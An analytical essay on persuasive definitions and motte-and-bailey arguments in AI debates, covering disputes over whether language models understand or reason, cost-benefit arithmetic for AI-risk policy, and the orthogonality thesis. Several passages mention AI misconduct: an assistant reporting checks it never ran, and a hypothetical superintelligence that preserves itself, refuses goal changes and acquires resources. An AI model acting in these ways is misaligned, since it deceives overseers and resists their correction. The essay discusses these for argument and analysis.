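When a definition's underlying theory is stated openly, readers can see which premise to dispute and can reject the theory. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) says it is controversial to claim that language models cannot understand, because the claim assumes a theory of meaning based on reference, which language games and abstract thought may not require. On the other side, *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) sets out a simple model of language, applies it to people, and argues that it cannot apply to language models because an "ambiguity barrier" prevents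 them from linking words to definite concepts. The paper states that this conclusion assumes current architectures and training methods.

Someone might say that a language model only predicts words, and that predicting words isn't real understanding. If a listener asks what a machine would have to do to understand, the speaker answers that whatever it did would still be prediction. This speaker has settled the question by wording. No experiment could show that any such system understands, yet the claim sounds like a research finding about these systems. Prediction may leave something out, but to show that, the speaker has to say what is missing and why it matters, as Bender and Koller did.

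The wording matters most when somebody draws a conclusion about danger. Suppose a sceptic argues that AI cannot be a serious threat because it understands nothing. Under Bender and Koller's definition of "understands", the argument is that AI cannot be a serious threat because it does not recover people's communicative intentions. That no longer sounds convincing, since a chess program recovers no intentions and still beats its programmers. The original argument is appealing because we ordinarily expect something that understands nothing to be incompetent, but the technical definition doesn't support that expectation. The sceptic needs a further premise about what a system without understanding cannot do. People who worry about AI also need more than proof that it understands, since a system could understand us perfectly and be harmless.

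Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper on the costs and dangers of large language models. They used it for a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". The phrase is a belittling new name rather than a redefinition of an existing term of praise. The paper explained it, but people who use it as a slogan usually don't. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* remarks that the question "Can you argue with a parrot?" sounds rhetorical, and a listener who accepts the name may feel there is nothing left to discuss.

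### "Real reasoning"

Højer (2025) argued against the word "reasoning" in more detail in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. He surveyed definitions and found that most amount to thinking about something logically and systematically. He then described a language model as a function that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word-piece. Training makes these probabilities match the patterns in the training data, but it does not guarantee that they follow the rules of logic.

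Højer proposed two measures of how far they do. If *t* is any change to the text that preserves its logic, such as swapping one person's name for another, the model's answers should barely move:

distance between κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

And if *y* follows from *x* by some rule of logic, the model should give *y* a high probability:

κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose Ann has five apples and buys three more, and a model gives "8" a probability of 0.95 and "7" a probability of 0.05. When the name is changed to Ben, the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.10. The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.05, so ε must be at least 0.05. To cover both versions, δ must be at least 0.10. For a perfect reasoner, ε and δ would both be zero.

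These measures turn a question about a word into one that an experiment could answer. But Højer added that the results would show only how stable κ is. It seems to follow that even a model with perfect scores would not be reasoning, in which case the definition settles the question whatever the evidence shows.

Højer's main argument also excludes too much. A computer running a proof-checking program is, like a language model, a function from finite inputs to outputs, so this description cannot show that a system is not following logic. The lack of guaranteed consistency cannot show it either. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that irrelevant changes should not sway a rational decision-maker. But they are famous for showing that such changes do sway people, so if reasoning requires guaranteed consistency, people don't reason either.

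Still, Højer meets Aberdein's criterion. He states his definitions, explains the theory, and proposes that researchers use another word, "inference", which has a settled meaning in statistics. (He says that "inference" lacks the psychological associations of "reasoning", though to most people it means drawing a conclusion, which is much the same thing.)

The best-known dispute of that year began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate steps before answering, on puzzles whose difficulty could be increased gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Beyond a certain difficulty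 the models' accuracy fell to zero, and near that point they wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. The models did no better when the researchers gave them the solution procedure.

Alex Lawsen objected in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that some answers had hit length limits and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models down for failing at impossible tasks. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that had spread further than he intended, but the objections were serious. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated some of the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. On solvable river crossings, the models handled more than 100 pairs of travellers, but they still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes 255 moves.

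So Apple's critics were right about the river crossings, and Apple's researchers had found a real weakness in the models of the time. Both points hold whatever thinking really is, but the word "illusion" in the paper's title depends on what counts as thinking, and the puzzles alone can't justify it. Many people would fail a test that required hundreds of consecutive moves without a slip, and a ten-line program could pass it, so the test is a poor criterion for thinking. The models' failure to use a procedure they had been given is better evidence of a shortcoming, since a patient person with pencil and paper could follow it. But that shows only that they were unreliable at following long procedures, a narrower claim that may not hold for later models.

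By 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether to describe AI in human terms. *Understanding Large Language Models* accepts that there are good reasons to doubt whether the models' apparent understanding is genuine, but argues that many strong objections to human terms rest on misconceptions about human cognition and AI. It cites evidence that these models can learn processes such as symbolic reasoning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that such terms seriously mislead the public and that researchers should replace them with plainer ones.

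### Definitions that let the models in

Much of LaCroix and colleagues' paper concerns redefinitions that favour the machines. One of their examples is the paper that popularized "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which Jason Wei and colleagues got models to write intermediate steps before answering. Wei's team left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but they wrote in their title that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Later technical reports credited chains of thought with improving "reasoning capabilities". LaCroix and colleagues argue that this phrase meant higher scores on standard benchmarks.

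If "reasoning" just means writing intermediate steps, the title says only that prompting for intermediate steps elicits intermediate steps. The important finding was that the steps led to more correct answers, and the paper could have reported this without the word "reasoning". Still, a method that improves answers by breaking a problem into parts has something in common with what people do when they reason, so the word keeps some of its ordinary meaning here.

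Defining understanding as success in tests is a similar move, and there is a respectable argument for it. Teachers accept a good exam result as proof of understanding without ever inspecting a student's inner representations. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why they can. Someone who understands what a haiku is could define one, write one on any subject, and tell whether any poem is a haiku. An exam tests only a tiny part of this, but it works because people misunderstand haiku in only a few of the possible ways, and examiners choose questions that catch those misunderstandings. The same questions may not catch a machine that misunderstands haiku in ways no person does.

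Suppose half of the candidates in an exam understand the subject, and 95 per cent of those who do will pass. If only 5 per cent of the others pass, someone who has passed has a 95 per cent chance of understanding the subject. Now suppose the candidates are machines, and 60 per cent of those without understanding also pass. If the other figures stay the same, the chance falls to 61 per cent. A pass is evidence of understanding in both cases, but its strength depends on how often candidates pass without understanding. Someone who defines understanding as passing has ruled out by definition that a candidate could pass without understanding, just as someone who says that prediction is never understanding has ruled out that a machine could understand by predicting.

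A performance-based definition is legitimate if the speaker discloses it and defends it. A researcher might say, "By 'understands' I mean that it answers correctly however we rephrase the question, because that is what our users need." Readers then know what they are getting. It becomes illegitimate when an advertiser reports that the system "understands your business" on the strength of a test score, and customers expect the judgement they would get from a person who understood it. (Announcements that a company has reached AGI, and descriptions of AI as a "normal" technology, raise the same question about what the word brings with it.)

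People worried about AI risk also use terms of this kind. LaCroix and colleagues list "scheming" among the terms with both a technical and an everyday sense. They also quote researchers who apply "deception" to language models but add in a footnote that they do not mean to imply consciousness or any equivalence with humans. A researcher may define deception as producing statements that conflict with information the system has encoded, but most people take the word to mean that somebody intended to fool them, which alarms them. Shackel's method of replacing the word with its definition shows which warnings depend on the everyday sense. A warning that an assistant reports passing checks it never ran does not depend on it, because that behavior is a problem whatever it is called.

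LaCroix and colleagues argue that when experts can foresee that the public will take a term in its everyday sense, caveats and scare quotes do not relieve them of responsibility, so they would not accept a footnote as sufficient disclosure. This goes only slightly further than Aberdein. He required the other person to recognize the definition for what it is, and a newspaper reader who never sees the footnote cannot do that. The two positions differ over readers who have seen it. Aberdein thought that a definer who explains and defends a redefinition may use it, while LaCroix and colleagues want researchers to avoid misleading terms altogether where they can. Their standard seems too strict for a paper whose readers know the convention, but reasonable for a press release.

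### How the two concepts connect

LaCroix and colleagues coined the word "glosslighting" for using technically redefined terms to evoke their familiar meanings while keeping the ability to deny them. Suppose a company says its model reasons, and customers take this to mean it thinks problems through. When a critic objects, the company explains that "reasoning" is the technical name for intermediate text. If the company then relies on the everyday meaning again in its next advertisement, that meaning is the bailey and the technical definition is the motte.

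Sceptics can do the same. Someone may claim that language models cannot reason and, when shown a model solving a new problem step by step, reply that it does not *really* reason. The philosopher Antony Flew illustrated this move with a Scot who says that no Scotsman takes sugar with his porridge and, on hearing of one who does, replies that no *true* Scotsman does. The revised claim is true by definition, so no counterexample can refute it, but it also gives no information about what Scotsmen eat. If the sceptic then predicts that models will fail at the next problem because they can't reason, the sceptic is using the original claim again.

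Glosslighting requires only that a speaker could retreat, whereas a motte-and-bailey doctrine requires that adherents actually retreat and then return. A persuasive definition requires no retreat. When the critic objects, the friend's defender repeats that "culture" truly means originality, and he would gladly keep arguing for that rather than fall back on a weaker claim. We can identify his persuasive definition from that one conversation, and we can reply by asking why originality should receive the praise that people had given to learning.

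## How to tell a fair charge from a false one

Critics sometimes accuse people of retreating to a weak claim that they have been defending all along. The philosopher Richard Chappell calls this mistake the "schmotte-and-bailey". The critic invents an extreme view and attributes it to the person accused.

Chappell was defending effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to find the most effective ways of helping others. He says its central idea is that promoting everybody's good, efficiently and impartially, deserves to be one of the many projects in a person's life. He writes that few people act on this idea, though few openly reject it. Critics tend to attack utilitarianism instead, the far more demanding theory that we should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall. When Chappell objected to this on Twitter, a couple of people replied that he was retreating from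 the movement's real view, which allegedly "entails the disintegration of America".

Chappell proposed two questions for judging a motte-and-bailey accusation. Would the speaker be satisfied if you accepted the weak claim? And do the speaker's commitments need the strong one? He said he would be satisfied if more people accepted the weak claim and acted on it. He also pointed out that someone who gives to more effective charities can still look after their children and do jury duty, so effective altruism's actual recommendations don't require anyone to be impartial all the time.

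A claim can be easy to defend and still be worth arguing for. Shackel's motte is a position that its holders don't want, but a speaker may want people to accept a truism that most of them ignore. For example, someone who tells a local council that AI could cause a catastrophe, and asks it only to read a report on the subject, may not want it to accept any stronger claim.

However, Chappell answers his first question with his own testimony, and his critics were doubting his sincerity. The second is easier to check, because anyone can look up what a person recommends and work out which claims the recommendation depends on.

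### Six tests

A fair charge needs evidence of both what a speaker wants, which Chappell's questions address, and what the speaker does under criticism, which Shackel's account describes. The first four tests below follow from Shackel's description, although he never set them out as a list. The last two are Chappell's questions, reworded so that a "yes" to either supports the charge.

1. The critic can quote both claims, in context, from the same speaker.
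2. The speaker offers no bridging premise from the weak claim to the strong one.
3. When someone challenges the strong claim, the speaker presents the weak claim as if it were the same thing.
4. The speaker later returns to the strong claim without new support.
5. The weak claim alone would not satisfy the speaker.
6. The speaker's recommendation needs the strong claim.

Imagine a columnist who writes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible. On the radio, a researcher gives him several reasons to think otherwise. He replies that nobody has shown the risk to be large, and that this is all he has ever said. A month later he writes that governments should stop requiring safety tests for advanced AI, because the risk is negligible.

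A critic can quote him making both claims. He gave no reason for thinking that a risk nobody has shown to be large must be tiny. On the radio he presented the weak claim as if it were the strong one, and he went back to the strong one without having learned anything new. He would not have been satisfied if the researcher had simply agreed that nobody has shown the risk to be large, because he wants the tests abolished. The remaining question is whether the case for abolishing them requires the strong claim, and answering it takes some arithmetic.

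Asking for a quotation rules out more accusations than any other test. Alexander's example of futurists who switch between two meanings of "singularity" is plausible, but he didn't name or quote any of them on Slate Star Codex, so a reader cannot check it. People also accuse each other of having a "vibe" as their bailey. A mood can mislead an audience, but a critic who wants to hold someone responsible for a claim has to find where they made it. Context matters too, since an "if" in the previous sentence can turn a forecast into a hypothetical, and newspaper writers often don't choose their own headlines.

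Shackel's charge against Foucault does better on this point, because Shackel quoted the exciting remarks about truth and the deflating definition from the same few pages of one book. But those passages don't show anyone challenging Foucault, or Foucault backing down and then returning to the exciting claims. Shackel wrote that the definition creates a motte to which Foucault "may retreat". To show that Foucault himself met the third and fourth tests, we would need his replies to critics. Shackel could answer that he was judging a doctrine with many adherents, some of whom did retreat.

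There is a good reason to be stricter than Shackel about individuals. It is very easy to build a motte-and-bailey out of one person's caution and another person's excitement. A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, a LessWrong post, argued that the charge is legitimate only if the same person shifts between the two claims, either in one work or across works that are meant to be consistent. (Accusations against groups need further evidence about what the members have jointly endorsed.)

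Critics should also apply the phrase "without new support" carefully when the subject is AI. Someone who withdrew a forecast in 2023 and made it again in 2026 might have been persuaded by three years of results, so the critic should check what that person cites the second time.

### What a recommendation needs

Weather forecasters have a rule for deciding when a small probability justifies action. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, described someone who can pay a cost C to prevent a loss L. If bad weather has a probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so it makes sense to pay whenever p is greater than C/L. He cited research that put this ratio at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A council with that ratio should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5 per cent. If it sends out the lorries at 15 per cent, it isn't predicting ice, and a clear road the next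 morning doesn't show that the council exaggerated the risk.

Most policies on AI would remove only part of the risk. Call that share r. Without the policy, the expected loss is pL. With it, we pay C and still face the remaining risk, so the expected total is C + p(1 − r)L. The policy pays if the second figure is smaller than the first:

C + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(rL).

Suppose that the loss is 100 units and that each policy would halve the risk.

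| Cost of the policy | Probability above which it pays | Does a 5% risk support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | yes |
| 2 | 4% | yes |
| 5 | 10% | no |
| 20 | 40% | no |
| 50 | never | no |

The 5 per cent is a realistic figure to test. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

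Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent can consistently recommend the policy that costs 0.5. A critic who says she must secretly believe doom is likely is making the false charge that Chappell described. To recommend the policy that costs 20, she needs a probability above 40 per cent, so she can't defend it by saying "even 5 per cent is far too high" unless she adds another premise.

The same table applies to the columnist. If safety tests cost 0.5 and halve the risk, abolishing them makes sense only if the risk is below 1 per cent. His fallback, that nobody has shown the risk to be large, could be true even if the risk were 5 per cent, so his recommendation depends on the strong claim. Opposing only the policy that costs 20 would have been easier to defend, because the risk would only have to be below 40 per cent, which a sceptic can argue without calling it negligible.

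The missing premise may be about the size of the loss or the effectiveness of the policy, rather than probability. If the loss is 1,000 units instead of 100, the policy that costs 20 is worthwhile above 4 per cent, so a 5 per cent risk is enough. But if the cheapest policy removes only a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile only above 5 per cent. People who argue about how likely a catastrophe is may really disagree about how bad it would be, or about whether anything would prevent it.

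Jones, an economist at Stanford, shows how far a small probability can go when the loss is very large. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. Allowing for the years that would pass before a disaster, he values the rest of an average American's life at roughly 120 times a year's consumption. If there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction and spending could remove half of it, removing that half is worth

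0.01 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6,

or 60 per cent of a year's GDP. Jones then allowed for how imperfectly money buys safety and for the consumption people would give up. With his baseline assumptions, the best level of spending came to 15.8 per cent of GDP, and to 8.3 per cent when he halved the initial risk. He placed no value on future generations in either case. The exceptions were mostly cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

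A speaker who recommends a burdensome policy doesn't necessarily need a high probability of doom to justify it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a burdensome treaty and cites several estimates of the risk in support, including Bengio's 20 per cent. If the loss from doom is 100 and its probability is 20 per cent, a treaty that halves the risk prevents an expected loss of 10, and one that removes nine tenths of the risk prevents 18. The treaty is justified if the losses it causes are no greater than that. The case for it therefore doesn't require near-certain doom, but does depend on how much loss the treaty would cause and whether it would work.

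*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, a sceptic, in order to disagree with him. McGinnis claims an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present, partly on the grounds that there is no consensus that such risks exist. That is a weak claim, since experts can fail to agree about a 5 per cent risk, which would be enough to justify a rule that imposes little burden. But McGinnis also argues that regulation would impede progress that brings extraordinary benefits. This bridging premise may be false of some rules, such as a duty to report accidents, but he has stated it openly, and a critic can dispute it without accusing him of a motte-and-bailey.

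### Where the arithmetic stops helping

Richardson pointed out that the weather model is limited because it assumes people can put the consequences into numbers and care only about their average expense in the long run. A council that grits its roads every winter can see how its costs average out, but humanity can go extinct only once, so there is no series of similar cases to average over. Many economists still use expected values for single decisions, but rejecting that approach is not an arithmetic error.

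The results also depend heavily on assumptions unrelated to the evidence about AI. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. A society with a mild aversion to risk would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction for that growth. With stronger aversion, the acceptable chance falls to 2 per cent or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption and want more years of life. If AI also halves death rates from disease, the acceptable chance rises to about 25 per cent even with strong aversion.

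*The Economics of p(doom)* assumed that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year, and still found that society should develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. That is less than a hundredth of Jones's highest threshold. Two people who both put the risk at 5 per cent could therefore disagree about whether to build AI without either of them shifting between claims.

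The formula also compares each policy only with doing nothing. Suppose there is a 50 per cent risk of losing 100 units. A policy that costs 20 and halves the risk passes the threshold. But if another policy costs 2 and removes 40 per cent of the risk, the expensive one removes only a further 10 per cent of the original risk. That reduction is worth 5 units and costs an extra 18.

Some people think cost-benefit analysis is the wrong method for catastrophes. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not recommend it when damage could be catastrophic. He asks only that regulators choose the least costly way to achieve their aims. On that approach, a person can support strict rules without claiming that p is above any threshold.

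A critic should therefore apply the sixth test using the speaker's own values and decision rule. If a campaigner says that any chance of extinction is unacceptable, her support for a ban doesn't depend on extinction being likely. The critic can still ask whether she applies that rule to pandemics and nuclear weapons. But if she argues that a ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that holds only if the strong claim is true, she needs to defend the strong claim.

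### The mirror check

Before making the charge, a critic should ask whether they would make it against someone on their own side, given the same evidence. It helps to rewrite the case with the sides swapped. Suppose a campaigner writes that AI will probably kill everyone. Challenged on the radio, she says that nobody can rule it out, and that this is all she has ever said. A month later she calls for a ban on advanced AI because it will probably kill everyone. She has done the same thing as the columnist. Anyone who thinks one of them argued dishonestly and the other spoke loosely needs to point to a difference other than the conclusion.

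The check applies to standards of evidence as well. A critic who would accuse a sceptic of a motte-and-bailey move by comparing a tweet with an academic paper written five years earlier should accept the same treatment of a researcher the critic admires, who may have changed her mind in the meantime. Someone who thinks "there is no consensus" is too weak a reason to reject regulation should consider whether a list of worried experts is enough to justify a treaty. The 2025 treaty proposal cites a survey on the chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. In that survey, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, so most put it lower.

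Passing the mirror check doesn't prove the charge, because a critic could be equally unfair to everyone, for instance by treating every qualification as a retreat. The check detects only favouritism, but favouritism is common enough in this debate to make the check worth doing.

### Objections to the tests

Nobody can see a speaker's intentions, and people rarely say that they are using a motte-and-bailey. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* wrote that "engaging in some mild motte-and-bailey" to build a broad coalition against AI risk was "not obviously a bad idea", and was part of the wisest path for campaigners. The commenter's example was a television message that would tell viewers that people they like agree nobody should build superintelligence, and then add that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all. It would not mention that some of those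 people reject the second statement. The commenter thought it would probably be a mistake to say falsely that they all accept it.

This is an admission of wanting viewers to believe more than the speaker has said. But it describes a misleading juxtaposition, in which nobody retreats from a claim or returns to one. So even an open statement of intent doesn't settle whether the pattern is present. The six tests don't require proof of intent, because what people say under challenge and afterwards is on record.

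The fifth test, which asks whether the weak claim would satisfy the speaker, has a more serious problem, because many people sincerely hold both claims. Chappell himself likes utilitarianism and is happy to defend it when that is the topic. Someone who thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe, and also that it probably will, would be pleased to win agreement on the first point but would still want to argue for the second. The test counts against her even though she has done nothing wrong.

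What she says next matters. She is offering a bridging premise if she says "Good, now let me explain why I think it's likely", but she is treating the argument as finished if she says "So you agree we're heading for disaster". The fifth test is therefore useful only together with the second. It can also go wrong in the opposite direction, since a patient campaigner may be satisfied with a small concession today if she plans to ask for a larger one next year.

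People can also make the charge to avoid an argument. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* illustrates this with an invented conversation about the "rationalist" community. A critic says that its members base all their thinking on explicit calculation. The writer offers articles in which members also recommend using emotion and intuition. The critic replies that those articles are just the motte. After that, no evidence can persuade the critic, who will count every moderate statement as part of the trick. The writer accepts that motte-and-baileys are real, but cannot remember any discussion that the term improved.

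That is a strong argument against using the term loosely, but it has less force against a critic who quotes the accused making the strong claim and can say what evidence would count in the accused's favour. In the invented conversation, the critic could have named one member who defends intuition in public and then tells newcomers to calculate everything. Without such an example, the articles are good evidence about what their authors believe.

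Even a justified charge doesn't refute the weak claim. Suppose a critic proves that the campaigner shifted between claims, and rejects her case for a ban. If the critic thinks there is a 5 per cent risk, the policy that costs 0.5 is still worth adopting.

### Three verdicts

The tests lead to one of three verdicts: motte-and-bailey, careless wording, or no fault. Motte-and-bailey is the right verdict when the first four tests all support the charge and the strong claim matters to the speaker, preferably because a recommendation depends on it. The columnist and the campaigner both deserve this verdict.

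Careless wording is far more common. A researcher might write in a blog post that AI "will" wipe us out, explain when asked that she meant "might", and correct the post. If she was recommending only more research on safety, "might" supports that just as well. Her mistake could still mislead readers, so it was worth pointing out. When someone has retreated to a weaker claim but not yet returned to the stronger one, carelessness is the harshest charge the evidence supports. But carelessness becomes harder to believe if she makes the same slip after several corrections, always in front of audiences who won't question it.

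People can make such slips without noticing. A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* admitted to doing so in private thought while reading Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*. The commenter accepted the book's thesis that there is no single place in the brain where experience comes together for an inner observer, but kept drifting back to the picture the book rejects. The commenter thought that shouting "motte and bailey" at someone in that state would only make them defensive. It is better to ask which claim they mean. It then helps to ask, as another commenter suggested, whether they would publicly tell their own side that the strong claim is false. A columnist who had merely been careless could print a correction. If he agrees in private that the risk may not be negligible but won't say so in his column, suspicion is reasonable.

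A motte-and-bailey charge is false if the speaker never made the strong claim, or made it openly and argued for it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* describes the suspicion that this thesis is a motte. But the thesis is close to the strongest claim anyone makes about AI, and nobody would choose it as an easy position to defend.

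The suspected baileys were further conclusions, such as that Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the problem is exactly right or that governments should set up a giant regulatory apparatus. The post's writer, who shares MIRI's alarm, thought these worries reasonable but said that MIRI had been fairly consistent in stating its drastic views openly, including that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. Readers can reject that policy and the forecast behind it without accusing MIRI of concealment. The writer added that MIRI's people are careful on a good day but don't always have good days, so the charge might still be fair for a particular interview or tweet.

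## The orthogonality thesis as a possibility claim and as a forecast

One of the most detailed motte-and-bailey charges against people worried about AI risk concerns what Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. His 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, states that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is only a means to something else. Bostrom's examples of final goals included counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. He was answering the many people who expect a machine far more intelligent than us to be wiser and kinder too, or at least to see that it ought not to kill us.

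Taken literally, the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds could exist. Critics say that people who fear AI defend it as a claim about what is possible, then use it to predict that advanced AI will have goals hostile to ours.

### Three statements of the thesis

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which includes prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that capacity to pursue any goal, so he pictured intelligence and motivation as perpendicular axes of a graph on which each point is a logically possible agent. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

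In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints "weak", but he dropped the word when he reworked the passage for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares the two versions and objects that the exceptions exclude so many combinations that, strictly speaking, they defeat the thesis. But it accepts that final goals could vary far more than our experience of people and animals suggests, which is all Bostrom needs to answer someone who assumes that intelligence brings kindness.

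Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General purpose intelligence*. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, and claimed only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

First, AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, works with any goal. Such an agent could, in a thought experiment, design a practical machine to serve its goal, so practical machines with that goal must be possible too. Second, if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with almost any goal they can understand. Human motives already range from a saint's to a serial killer's, and someone with a gun to his head will work hard at nearly anything. Third, whoever builds a superintelligence will want it to share their goals and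 will try to keep its goals from changing. Anyone who thinks that all superintelligences would arrive at the same morality has to explain why all those attempts would fail.

Armstrong argued against the instinct that a sufficiently smart AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He wrote that his paper would succeed if it forced people who think this to give reasons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong form. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, twisted or inefficient. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. A machine that simply wanted paperclips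 would face the same planning problem, so Yudkowsky saw no reason for it to be worse at solving it. The machine would also refuse to change its goal, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders and not want them to happen.

The label "strong" is easy to misread. Both forms of the thesis are about what somebody could build, and the possible designs include both a paperclip-maker and a nice AI. Arbital states explicitly that neither form implies anything about which one a researcher would want to build.

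### Cooper's charge

Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that effective altruists who urge others to work on AI tend to slide between three claims:

- The motte: almost any motivation could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- The "inner bailey": there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so caution is wise until we can be very confident that it won't.
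- The "outer bailey": intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so aligning AI with human values is extremely unlikely.

Cooper thought the second claim plausible and did not try to refute it, but objected that arguments for the first claim have almost no bearing on the second, and that by confusing the two, people may have given AI too high a priority over other causes. Cooper blamed the confusion on the name Bostrom and Armstrong used, and did not accuse them of trying to mislead anyone. Many people who know some statistics take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests the outer bailey.

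To see how much the claims differ, suppose that engineers build 1,000 modestly capable systems and 1,000 highly capable ones, then count how many in each group have friendly goals.

| | Friendly, of 1,000 modest systems | Friendly, of 1,000 highly capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 500 | 990 |
| World B | 500 | 10 |
| World C | 900 | 900 |

The motte is true in all three worlds because every combination of intelligence and goals occurs in each. Intelligence and goals are unrelated only in World C, where nine in ten highly capable systems are friendly. So even if intelligence and goals are unrelated, the conclusion that misalignment is almost certain requires the further premise that friendly goals are rare among the systems people build.

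According to Cooper, people supply this premise by picturing an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival. Yudkowsky's entry uses the same large numbers legitimately, to argue that a strange mind could exist. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. But this argument is a poor guide to how often strange minds will turn up, since engineers don't pick programs at random. *Counting arguments and AI* makes a similar point about phone autocorrect, which has a vast number of options but does much better than chance because it doesn't work by checking them all.

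Cooper reported several conversations that suggest some people do believe the outer bailey. In them, effective altruists answered doubts about the level of risk by paraphrasing Bostrom's line about the axes of a graph. They were treating a picture of his conclusion as if it were an argument, and one that counted against someone who merely doubted that misalignment was likely.

Cooper also ran two polls. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents said that the thesis implies "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. Someone then pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean only that neither strictly implies the other. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 respondents chose options that described theoretical possibility. But Cooper thought that an early comment calling the statistical reading clearly false had probably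 discouraged people from choosing it.

If the wording and the comment had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The polls are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a question than of what they believe. Cooper guessed that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who knew the thesis misread it, which means only that the mistake is neither rare nor universal. Two readers of the post confirmed that it happens. One had thought, until reading it, that the thesis was the main reason researchers were worried. The other had never distinguished "no known law" from "almost no correlation", and said that the word "orthogonal" had suggested the latter.

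Some of the published examples that Cooper added later are better evidence. A paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues on preparing for global catastrophes described a superintelligence's goals as "essentially arbitrary", and cited Bostrom for it. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asked in a comment why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think we will. He was inviting the other side to supply a reason, and an obvious one is that developers will aim at the target. A third example is weaker. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill wrote that the aims of a runaway AI would almost certainly differ from humanity's. He was describing the scenario that people associate with Bostrom's book, and aims can differ from ours without being unrelated to them.

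### From possible to likely

People on the worried side need several more premises to get from the motte to a forecast of catastrophe. The full argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including goals that conflict with human survival.
2. Whatever its final goal, it would probably try to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources.
3. Training will probably give it a final goal that differs from the one its developers intended.
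4. Nobody will correct the difference in time.
5. So a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

The orthogonality thesis is the first premise, and it establishes only that the danger is not zero. Suppose someone is certain of the thesis, gives the second premise a 90 per cent chance, and gives the third and fourth 50 per cent each, assuming in each case that the earlier premises are true. They would then estimate the chance of catastrophe by this route at 22.5 per cent. If they cut the third premise to 5 per cent, their estimate would fall to 2.25 per cent, even though they are still certain of the thesis.

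Some people reject even the first premise. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* bases its case against the thesis on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and puts the probability of realism at about 85 per cent. But a machine might know what is right and not care, so the objector also has to show that moral knowledge would motivate any mind that had it, including one built to want only paperclips.

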